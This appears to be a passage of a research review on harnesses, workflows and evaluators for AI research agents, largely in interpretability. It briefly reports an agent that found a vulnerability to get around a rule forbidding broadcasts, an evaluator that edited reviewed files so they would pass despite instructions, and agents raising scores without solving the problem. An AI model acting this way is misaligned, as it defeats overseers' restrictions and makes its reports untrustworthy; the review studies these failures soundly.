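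Zhang presents this as a bet and offers little evidence for it in the essay, but it fits how companies already sell their models. Liu points out that frontier models come inside general-purpose harnesses, some with a mode that runs more subagents in parallel. If Zhang is right, future models will organise their own work partly because their developers have built a harness into the product. That would not help people who design procedures for one field. Zhang's scaffold is meant for any task, and he wants to train models to use it, so it is much closer to Sutton's general methods than to a fixed routine for finding circuits.

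### Harnesses that models write for other models

People may not have to write the harnesses that weaker models still need. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build harnesses for weaker ones. The test questions were about theory of mind, such as what one character believes about another's beliefs. Each builder had 195 questions with answers and could write, test and revise any program around the weaker model. The researchers then ran the finished harness on 3,900 questions. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91, and every builder they tried produced an improvement.

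Most of the gain came from moving work out of the weaker model. The harnesses identified the type of question, worked out many answers with ordinary code, and enforced the right answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, a set of rules could answer the questions with almost no help from the model. Builders that reasoned for longer wrote better harnesses. Gemini-3.5-flash, a stronger target, gained less than GPT-5.4-mini, as premise 3 predicts.

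These harnesses were tailored to four fixed sets of questions and would be of little use elsewhere. Their builders could also score each version against known answers. In the experiment described earlier, Claude Fable 5 had only results and logs to work from when it revised a research scaffold, which may be why it did so much worse. This suggests that the team with one year might be able to have a strong model write the circuit-finding routine for a cheaper one, provided the team supplied test networks with known circuits.

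### Parts that compensate and parts that do not

Several of these sources distinguish between parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses and parts that do something else. Liu expects the first kind, such as detailed instructions, to become unnecessary, but writes that parts which manage context or separate roles "do not obviously depend on model strength". Some developers in Lyu and colleagues' study made nearly the same distinction. The experiments support this distinction, with some complications.

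**Access** is the clearest case, because a more capable model still can't read a file or run an experiment unless something lets it. Access to files and code made the largest difference in Brilliantov and colleagues' study. Anthropic designed its agent service on this principle, separating the record of a session, the harness, and the environment where code runs so that engineers can replace any of them without disturbing the others. The company compares its interfaces to an operating system's command for reading files, which works the same way on a 1970s disk and a modern drive. The service is too new to show whether its interfaces will last as long.

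**Context management** has a more mixed record. Tasks longer than a model's context will always need some way of carrying information forward, but particular methods can hurt performance, and they go out of date, as the resets for Sonnet 4.5 did. Hu and colleagues added a component that compressed an agent's history. It cut the text that the two strongest models had to read by 54% and 77%, but lowered their ProgramBench scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the summaries dropped details that the agents needed later. Anthropic's service keeps the complete record outside the model's context, and each harness determines which parts the model sees. A later harness can therefore show different parts, because nothing has been lost.

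Verification remains useful for tasks that a model can't yet do reliably. Hu and colleagues tried two sets of subagents on ProgramBench. The first divided the work into the usual stages of software development, such as analysing requirements and designing the architecture, and lowered both models' scores. The second studied how the original program behaved, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the result before submission. It raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, more than any other single component. Both sets divided the work, but the second gave the agents better evidence about whether their program was right.

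A stronger model can check more of its own work, so Anthropic's evaluator became unnecessary on easier tasks. But models tend to praise their own output, and the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder self-critical.

**Restrictions** may become more important as models improve. One developer told Lyu and colleagues that an agent forbidden to broadcast messages spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around the rule. Anthropic keeps passwords and access tokens where an agent's code cannot reach them, because giving the agent a limited token would still mean guessing what a clever model can't do with it.

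A single tool can combine different kinds of parts. For example, the team's proposed notebook interface gives an agent access to a loaded model, and it also includes standing instructions that compensate for one model's habits. If each part is easy to switch off, the team can test the parts one at a time whenever a new model comes out and delete those that no longer help.

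## How research agents respond to imposed structure

Brilliantov and colleagues found that a strong agent working in one long session did at least as well as four specialised harnesses. Their agents had a clear goal and could score every attempt. Researchers also have to decide what to try and, often, what would count as an answer. Agents might need more guidance with these decisions, or fixed steps might hinder them even more than in engineering.

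### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic ran the fullest experiment on this question in 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how AI agents worked on an open problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without always knowing the right answers. The experiment used a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labels the training data, with many mistakes, and a stronger model is trained on those labels. The stronger model could reproduce the mistakes, but it may already be able to do better. The agents' task was to find a training method that brings out this ability.

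The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{s_{\text{method}} - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's performance, $s_{\text{true}}$ is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, and $s_{\text{method}}$ is the strong model's performance after training with the new method. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

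The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Together, the agents worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had an isolated workspace with the existing methods, code for training models, and a tool that returned scores. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. Nobody told them in what order to propose ideas, run small tests, and train models.

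The comparison favours the agents, who could invent new methods and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, while the two people only tuned existing methods. The agents also raised their scores in several ways that the researchers had not foreseen, so it matters whether their methods worked elsewhere. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting only the settings. The best one worked on both tasks, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. That method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on coding.

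One of the agents' best methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original setting, failed when researchers tried it on a production model. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and the strong model's own prediction, and trains the student on the corrected labels. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The model's predictions about the replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those predictions badly, since they tried only one-token answers. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

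### Loose directions, fixed steps and ready-made ideas

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents to test whether guidance helps. Each agent in one team was given a different, loosely stated research direction to start from, while the agents in the other team chose their own. The team with assigned directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score.

To see why, the researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training and data filtering. They then measured how widely the agents had spread out, using Shannon entropy:

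$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. If all nine work on the same family, $H$ is zero, and if each works on a different one, it is about 3.2 bits. Agents without assigned directions soon crowded into a few families, particularly self-training. Those with directions stayed spread out.

So some structure from people did help, but a loose direction only tells an agent where to start looking and leaves it to decide how to work. Loose directions also help when copies of the same model work as a team, because the copies otherwise tend to favour the same idea. Better models could easily have this problem too.

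Other kinds of structure did badly during development. The researchers tried a fixed sequence in which an agent proposed ideas, planned, wrote code, ran a quick test, trained in full, analysed the results and started again. Agents did better without it. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the sequence went on to full training anyway, while agents without it would first run a small experiment to check the assumption.

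Ready-made ideas did much worse than loose directions. The researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the pool leaned heavily towards a few directions, again including self-training. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but failed. An agent that develops its own ideas as it goes can change course after an early bad result, instead of spending computation on a plan it made before it had any evidence.

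Shared records helped most when agents could browse them. The researchers tried a database with keyword search, a more flexible search tool on a remote server, and a full copy of everyone's findings in each agent's workspace. The local copy worked best. Agents using the remote tool still mostly searched by keyword, so they missed findings they did not know to look for.

Wen and colleagues call these comparisons of workflows, idea pools and record-keeping preliminary because they did not validate them at full scale. The task was also outside interpretability, and agents could get a score for any method they trained. Even so, the fixed sequence closely resembles the routine that the team with one year might impose on its circuit-finding agents, so this result counts against that routine. The local records resemble the team's shared service, and the record-keeping comparison suggests that agents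 should be able to read through the whole record of experiments as well as search it.

### When human ideas made no difference

A later, larger study involving two of the same researchers had a different result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. The agents had to improve scores on several public benchmarks for each behaviour without significantly harming general ability, and they could not train a model on answers from a stronger one.

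For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The researchers then tested a leading method for each behaviour on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and the gains persisted.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience of AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. These ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

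The next experiment tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement one person's idea faithfully before they could improve or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents in a team five different human ideas did not help either.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that assigned directions help, but the studies differ in several ways that might explain the results, and the experiments cannot separate these explanations. The human ideas were specific, while the earlier directions were loose. All the agents in the later study also read a literature survey written by four other agents, so even those without a human idea knew the main options. Variety may also have mattered less. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, and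 agents that explored more widely did not score higher. The newer model may also have needed less help.

The later study still imposed structure on its agents. In every round, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard, ranks several possible methods, writes a short paper about its choice, gets its code approved, trains the model and submits it for scoring. Much of this structure exists so that people can check the work. For example, the harness freezes each paper before the agent sees any results, so the agent cannot invent a justification afterwards. The researchers would have a reason to keep these rules even if they slowed or constrained the agents.

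The researchers tested removing other parts of the harness, using sycophancy as the example. Without the forum, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement instead of 23.3%. Without the literature review, they achieved 20.7% instead of 29.4%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was a single run, so these figures are only suggestive, but the benefit of the forum agrees with what Wen and colleagues found about sharing.

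### Research without a ready-made score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model calls, and additional money for GPUs. People who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

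The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Some of this impressed the reviewers, who also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions did not follow from them.

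This study also tested imposed structure. In pilot runs, agents had settled on an approach too early, so the researchers told them to spend longer exploring. For the first 48 hours, an agent could not start writing its paper unless a second agent judged that it had explored enough. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method had given some positive results. The other agent explored for longer, but still committed to an approach 40 hours earlier than planned.

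The rule set a minimum time, but the agents' main weakness was how they judged evidence. They started with their most ambitious hypotheses and rejected them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, which left only the least interesting ones. Required reviews did not help much either. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

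The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor harness is unlikely to be the main explanation. But two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way.

Chen and colleagues point out that some kinds of bad behaviour have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one, so agents would have no score to improve. Other alignment problems may appear only when an AI system works for days. Observing them reliably could take many long runs, so agents could try far fewer ideas. Even where a score exists, agents may raise it without solving the intended problem, as some of Wen and colleagues' agents did.

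Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded, while agents given the questions of unpublished papers failed. This may be because Chen and colleagues' agents could combine and adjust techniques already in the literature, and each attempt took only about half an hour of training. On this evidence, premise 3 of the bitter-lesson objection holds best where known methods solve much of the problem and feedback is quick. Where the premise fails, imposing fixed steps won't necessarily help, as the 48-hour rule showed.

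### Notebooks and designed workflows in interpretability

Interpretability lies between these cases. An agent can often run an experiment on a small network and get a numerical result in seconds, but that result is rarely enough to show whether an explanation is right.

Goodfire had used agents for several months when it published its advice in 2025. Its biggest lesson was to give them a live notebook, like the one Scribe uses. A notebook keeps a large model loaded and puts the code, results and comments in one place where people can check them. Agents that write ordinary scripts instead tend to leave many nearly identical files. Goodfire considers human checking the main bottleneck.

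In one early test, Goodfire gave its agent a genomics model, a sparse autoencoder, a bacterium's genome and example code for loading all three. It asked the agent to find interesting features, without telling it what to look for or which steps to take. The agent found a feature that responded to ribosomal RNA genes, one that human researchers had also found and published.

Goodfire doubts that anyone can reduce ambitious research to a checklist, and often finds it worthwhile to have several agents try different approaches to the same open question. It also expects agents and people to need increasingly similar resources, above all clear software and good documentation, so it advises against thinking too much about building "for agents". These views rest on practical experience without controlled comparisons, and the company has an interest in showing that its agents work. But a notebook mostly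 provides access, and access also made the largest difference in Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments.

Other researchers have designed the investigation itself. In the system built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, a supervisor coordinates two more specialised agents. One searches for features whose activity differs between groups of prompts, and the other explains a chosen feature as follows:

1. It proposes several hypotheses about what activates the feature.
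2. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not.
3. It runs the texts through the network and scores the hypothesis on seven measures.
4. It revises the hypotheses where they scored badly, and repeats the process.

A standard explanation of one feature, written in a single attempt, mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology. After testing, the system found that the feature responded to informal French.

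A refined explanation ranked highest for 64% of features when the system ran on GPT-4o mini, 79% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% on Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence for refinement than they seem, because the original explanation competed against the results of four rounds of refinement. If all five were equally good, a refined one would still rank highest 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the original did so more often than the 20% expected by chance. Refinement also cost 34 times as much as a single attempt, though still less than a cent per feature.

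On the sparse models from the quotation-mark study, the system's search procedure took less than two minutes to find two of the four important first-layer neurons that people had spent about a day identifying. It missed the neuron that becomes active at any quotation mark, because it looks for neurons that distinguish one category of prompt from the others, and single and double quotation marks were separate categories. It also missed the neuron that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, because it measured activity at a different point in the network. The procedure is fast because its designers decided in advance what an important neuron looks like, but it misses neurons that don't fit that description.

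Parkhamchuk and Payne, writing on the forum LessWrong, took a different approach. They examined 50 feature explanations from Delphi, a library that shows a language model texts that activate a feature and asks what they have in common. They judged 19 of the explanations faulty, and built an agent with tools to address each type of fault:

- For explanations that were too broad or too narrow, the agent could test examples near the boundary.
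- Some features affect the model's next word more than they reflect its input. For these, the agent could amplify or suppress the feature and watch what the model wrote.
- For incorrect explanations, it could score its current version and revise it.
- For unclear explanations, it could save insights during the investigation and retrieve them before writing the final version.

The agent averaged 81.6% on 27 features, and Delphi averaged 83.8%. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both. The agent rarely used the tool for amplifying features, because it didn't raise the agent's score. In one run, the agent rephrased an explanation 45 times for a gain of 2%. Parkhamchuk and Payne thought the agent's explanations were often more readable than Delphi's, so the scores may understate their quality.

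Neither Marin-Llobet and Ferrando nor Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their system with a plain agent that had the same access and budget. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando argue that using separate agents keeps each agent's context focused, but their experiments compare refinement with a single attempt. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving their agent a notebook with full access to the sparse autoencoder, but chose fixed tools because they expected them to be cheaper and easier to debug. Their agent already cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. The choice may well have been sensible, but without the comparison it is unclear whether the tools helped.

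### A workflow against a plain agent

Two other studies compared different amounts of freedom more directly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used six circuits that people had already explained. In one version, Claude Opus 4.1 received the results of a standard set of experiments and explained each component in a single attempt. In the other, an agent using the same model designed its own experiments, calling its tools about 14 times per component. The two versions agreed with the published explanations about equally well. However, the model may have remembered or guessed some of those explanations, which would hide any benefit from better experiments.

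Khan and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison by running Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, on 31 of their test circuits. It had the same underlying model and information as HyVE, but not HyVE's workflow of observation, hypothesis and validation. Both identified the circuit's overall task 77% of the time. HyVE was better at categorising and describing individual components, and 94% of its code ran without errors, compared with 69% for Claude Code. HyVE analyses every component separately, so it may also have used more computation.

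The more important difference was that the plain agent intervened in the network to test its explanation in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it inferred the answer from examples of the network's input and output without loading the network. Its conclusions about the task were as accurate as HyVE's, but many of its claims about how the network worked had no causal support.

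Khan and colleagues also removed parts of the workflow and measured how often HyVE still identified the task, this time on all 84 circuits.

| Model | Full workflow | Without observation | Without validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Qwen, by far the weakest model, lost the least when a stage was removed. Premise 3 would suggest the opposite, but a model can benefit from an experiment stage only if it can design an experiment and get its code to run. The results do not show that Claude needs HyVE, because removing a stage from a fixed workflow also stops the model from doing that work at another time, whereas Claude Code could observe or intervene at any point.

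This suggests that the team with one year should require a causal test for every explanation but let the agent decide how to reach the explanation. An evaluator could enforce that requirement. The agent could still skip the observation stage when it already had a good hypothesis, or return to that stage after an unexpected result.

### Searching 131,072 features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well agents organise an interpretability search for themselves. It reports results for ten agents on 20 tasks. Each task names a concept, such as Portuguese or clinical symptoms, and the agent has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features of one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agent writes texts, sees which features they activate, and compares candidates for as long as it likes before submitting one.

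The benchmark compares that feature with a reference chosen by experts. One score measures how prominent the feature is among all those active on relevant texts:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $r_f$ and $r_{\text{exp}}$ are the average positions of the submitted and expert features in a list ordered by activity. Matching the expert feature gives 100. A second score measures selectivity, meaning how well the feature separates relevant texts from misleading and unrelated ones. The third measures steering. The researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, and an AI judge rates how strongly the concept appears, compared with ordinary output and with the effect of a random change. The overall score is the average of the three.

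The table shows five of the ten agents, with the average number of texts each wrote and features it tested per task.

| Agent | Texts | Features tested | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | | | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 39 | 32 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78 | 80 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 | 14 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
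| Grok 4.6 | 62 | 52 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115 | 20 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The top three agents scored within a point of each other but searched very differently. Opus 5 tested almost six times as many features as Sonnet 5, while Kimi K3 wrote half as many texts as Opus 5 and seldom went back to look for new candidates. A routine based on any one of these strategies would probably not have suited the other two agents. Models that do well on general tests also tended to do well on this one, so stronger models may do better without a special workflow.

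Agents were often good at designing experiments. When Opus 5 was looking for a feature that represents cats, it tested a promising candidate on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The candidate responded to both, so Opus 5 rejected it for detecting the letters "cat" rather than the animal.

The agents were less reliable at reading the results. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 wrote matching texts in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to the English text than to the Portuguese one. GLM-5.2 saw a strong response to a medical history that contained no symptoms, dismissed it as negligible, and chose a feature that detected the format of clinical documents. A fixed routine that included a comparison with control texts would not have prevented either mistake, because both agents had already made the comparison.

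The overall score can also undervalue a feature that is useful for steering. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese separated the texts perfectly and steered the model toward Portuguese slightly better than the expert's. But it was only weakly active, so it scored 4 out of 100 for rank and 64 overall.

Agents fell furthest behind the experts on steering, and the benchmark's design may partly explain this. During the search, the interface reported only how active features were, so agents could not try steering the model before choosing a feature. Some of the expert features came from a public collection that people already used for steering. Adding a steering function to the interface would show how much of the gap comes from the lack of this access, and each agent could still search in its own way.

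## Do verified data and independent checks stay useful?

Opus 5 submitted a "Portuguese" feature that responded more strongly to English, even though it had already run the comparison that should have ruled the feature out. Better models will make fewer mistakes of this kind, but anyone who receives an explanation from an agent will still have to check whether it is correct. People who favour preparing for future AI expect verified data and evaluators to remain useful for this, however strong models become.

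### The argument from independence

A stronger model can make a workflow obsolete by choosing a better one, but its results still need to be checked, because its general ability doesn't show that a particular result is right. That takes evidence that would probably have turned out differently if the result were wrong.

Suppose that a fraction $w$ of an agent's explanations are wrong, and that a check misses a fraction $m$ of the wrong ones. The share of all explanations that are wrong and pass anyway is then

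$$e = w\,m$$

If $w$ is 20% and $m$ is 10%, $e$ is 2%. But $m$ depends on which errors the agent makes. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it may share the misunderstanding behind an error, and $m$ could then be close to 100% for errors of that type. A better model lowers $w$, so people might eventually trust its results without checking each one, but they would still need a check to learn that $w$ had become small.

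The argument therefore needs a check that does not share the model's errors. A simple program can provide this check. If it ablates a circuit and measures the effect, it returns the same number whatever the agent believes about the circuit. A human expert who reads only the agent's report may do worse, because the report can make the agent's errors convincing.

The argument gives less reason to prepare answers in advance when a strong model can supply evidence that a weaker checker can verify. A model might write a proof that no person could have found, and a proof-checking program such as Lean can still confirm every step. Causal experiments, such as ablations, are the nearest equivalent in interpretability. An agent can share its circuit, code and inputs, and anyone with the network's weights can repeat the experiment.

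Experiments establish less than proofs do. A circuit may pass a test on the inputs the agent chose and fail on others, and its description may go beyond what the experiment measured. So people still have to decide which tests a circuit must pass. They also need some cases with known answers, because estimating $m$ requires running the check on explanations known to be wrong and counting how many it misses.

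### Published explanations as an answer key

The known answers that take the least effort to get are the ones human researchers have already published. In the study that found an agent and a single-attempt system about equally accurate, Haklay and colleagues were mainly investigating whether such answers make a good test. They took six published circuit analyses, on networks from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. In one task, the network reads which object is in which box and has to recall the contents of one of them. Their system described each component and then grouped components with similar roles. A second model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the published ones.

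Some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent could have lost marks for describing this head accurately.

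The models had also seen at least one of the answers. Without running any experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 could list the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit by layer and number and give their roles. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of this circuit. This was not obvious from the agent's work, because Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, usually avoided the original paper's terms, and still got some of the components wrong. So an imperfect score is not evidence that a model worked out its answers from the experiments.

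To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its experimental results by mixing them with shuffled ones:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy hardly changed until $\alpha$ passed 0.7, then fell sharply. If Claude had been reciting the published answer, the noise would have made no difference, so it must have used the evidence to some extent. It is less clear how Claude stayed accurate at lower noise. It may have filled the gaps from memory or made out the original pattern through the noise.

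A model can also match a published explanation by guessing, without remembering it or doing the research. Researchers have explained few circuits in detail, and they mostly chose simple behaviours, so a model can often guess how a network might perform the task. Claude did this for the task with the boxes. An explanation that matches the published answer also gets the same score whether the agent tested it carefully or guessed it.

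### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the network's behaviour almost unchanged. One set of weights in a head, KQ, determines which positions it attends to, and another, OV, determines what information it passes on. The researchers swap each set separately, measure how far the network's predictions of the next token move, and average the two results:

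$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the swap leaves the predictions unchanged. A silhouette score then compares each head's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores for better groupings. The table gives the scores for random groups, the published groups and the agent's groups. The agent produced fifteen groupings for each task.

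| Task | Random | Published | Agent, average | Agent, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, which suggests that the test measures something real. On three tasks the agent's best grouping scored higher than the published one, though taking the best of fifteen attempts inflates the agent's score. A test on the network itself can show when an agent has done better than people, which is important because an answer key based on people's work would count any improvement as an error. People can also run the test on a network that no one has studied, so a model could not have memorised the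 result.

Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, and it checks how an agent groups them but not how it describes each group. An agent that sorted the heads perfectly but misdescribed every group would therefore get a perfect score. A team that used the test would need another way to check the descriptions, such as using them to predict what each head will do on new inputs.

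### Rerunning the research

In November 2025 Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago said in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck was no longer getting agents to run experiments. It was now reviewing and trusting their work. Tan's group built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator based on Claude Code, to do some of the reviewing. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe three kinds of check:

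1. **Coherence:** the evaluator compares the original plan, the code and the final report, looking for claims that the results do not support and methods that changed without explanation.
2. **Reproducibility:** one agent repeats the experiments without access to the report, so that it cannot copy the conclusions. Another compares its results with the original ones.
3. **Generalisability:** an agent tests whether the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

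Each check is a list of yes-or-no questions. The researchers ran every evaluation three times, and an item passed only if it passed all three.

One evaluation covered 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were code published by people, and the other twenty came from AI agents that had either replicated a known result or investigated an open question. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. Many of these failures were ordinary problems such as missing packages, but others undermined the conclusion. One agent reported strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the original effect, so the circuit alone pushed the network slightly towards the wrong answer. Another agent measured its circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not say so.

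Human experts using the same checklists as MechEvalAgent found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and found 51 that the experts missed. It usually finished within half an hour for agents' work and about an hour for people's, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each piece of work, so the figures give little indication of how often experts would agree with one another.

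When the researchers stopped the evaluator from running code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%. Careful reading did not make up for the lost evidence. The evaluator marked too many items as failing, rather than passing too many, probably because it could not confirm the sound ones. This supports the argument from independence fairly directly, since the evaluator's judgement was reliable only when it could produce its own results.

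The evaluator also needed safeguards beyond its prompt. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then strictly limited file access and added a version-control system that would reveal any change. They used Claude Code for every evaluation and suggest trying a mixture of models, which would make shared errors less likely.

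Tan said that nobody knew how to evaluate an evaluator like this one. Networks with planted circuits partly solve this problem. The team with one year could write true and false explanations of circuits it had planted, then count how many of the false ones its evaluator accepted. This would give an estimate of $m$, at least for the kinds of falsehood the team had thought of.

### Judging which research to do

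MechEvalAgent checks whether research is sound, and Bai and colleagues leave judging its novelty and importance to human reviewers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer, to find out whether AI could take over some of that judging too.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

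At first, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, and counting only judgements the researchers were strongly confident in, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other. For the 92 pairs in the final benchmark, they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

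The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. General progress did not obviously help, since Opus 4.5 and the later Opus 5 both scored within the range expected from guessing.

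Some of the failures had simple causes. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the people and Fable 5, since the people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web.

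Results look very different when experiments produce a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about 30 times the cost.

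In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but they mostly failed to choose better questions.

These findings suggest that people will have to choose research questions for longer than they have to design experiments. But *TASTE* can show only that researchers disagree with the models' choices, not that those choices are worse. A future model that recognised good research better than these ten people did might still score low. Verified data about a network does not have this weakness, because an ablation has the same effect whichever explanation people prefer. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes giving agents, even untrusted ones, the tasks that anyone can score, while people decide which scores are worth raising.

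### How test data goes out of date

Some data loses its value when people stop using the network it describes. All but one of Haklay and colleagues' tasks concern versions of GPT-2 or Pythia-160M, and the exception concerns LLaMA-7B. A method that recovers the roles of 18 attention heads may not work on a frontier model.

Once answers enter a model's training data, they can no longer test whether the model can do research. The obvious remedy is to keep the answers secret. Sherburn has not released the *TasteVal* tasks, and Baig and colleagues provide theirs to safety researchers on request. But outsiders cannot easily correct mistakes in a secret answer key. Haklay and colleagues could dispute a claim about the Pythia head's role only because someone had published it.

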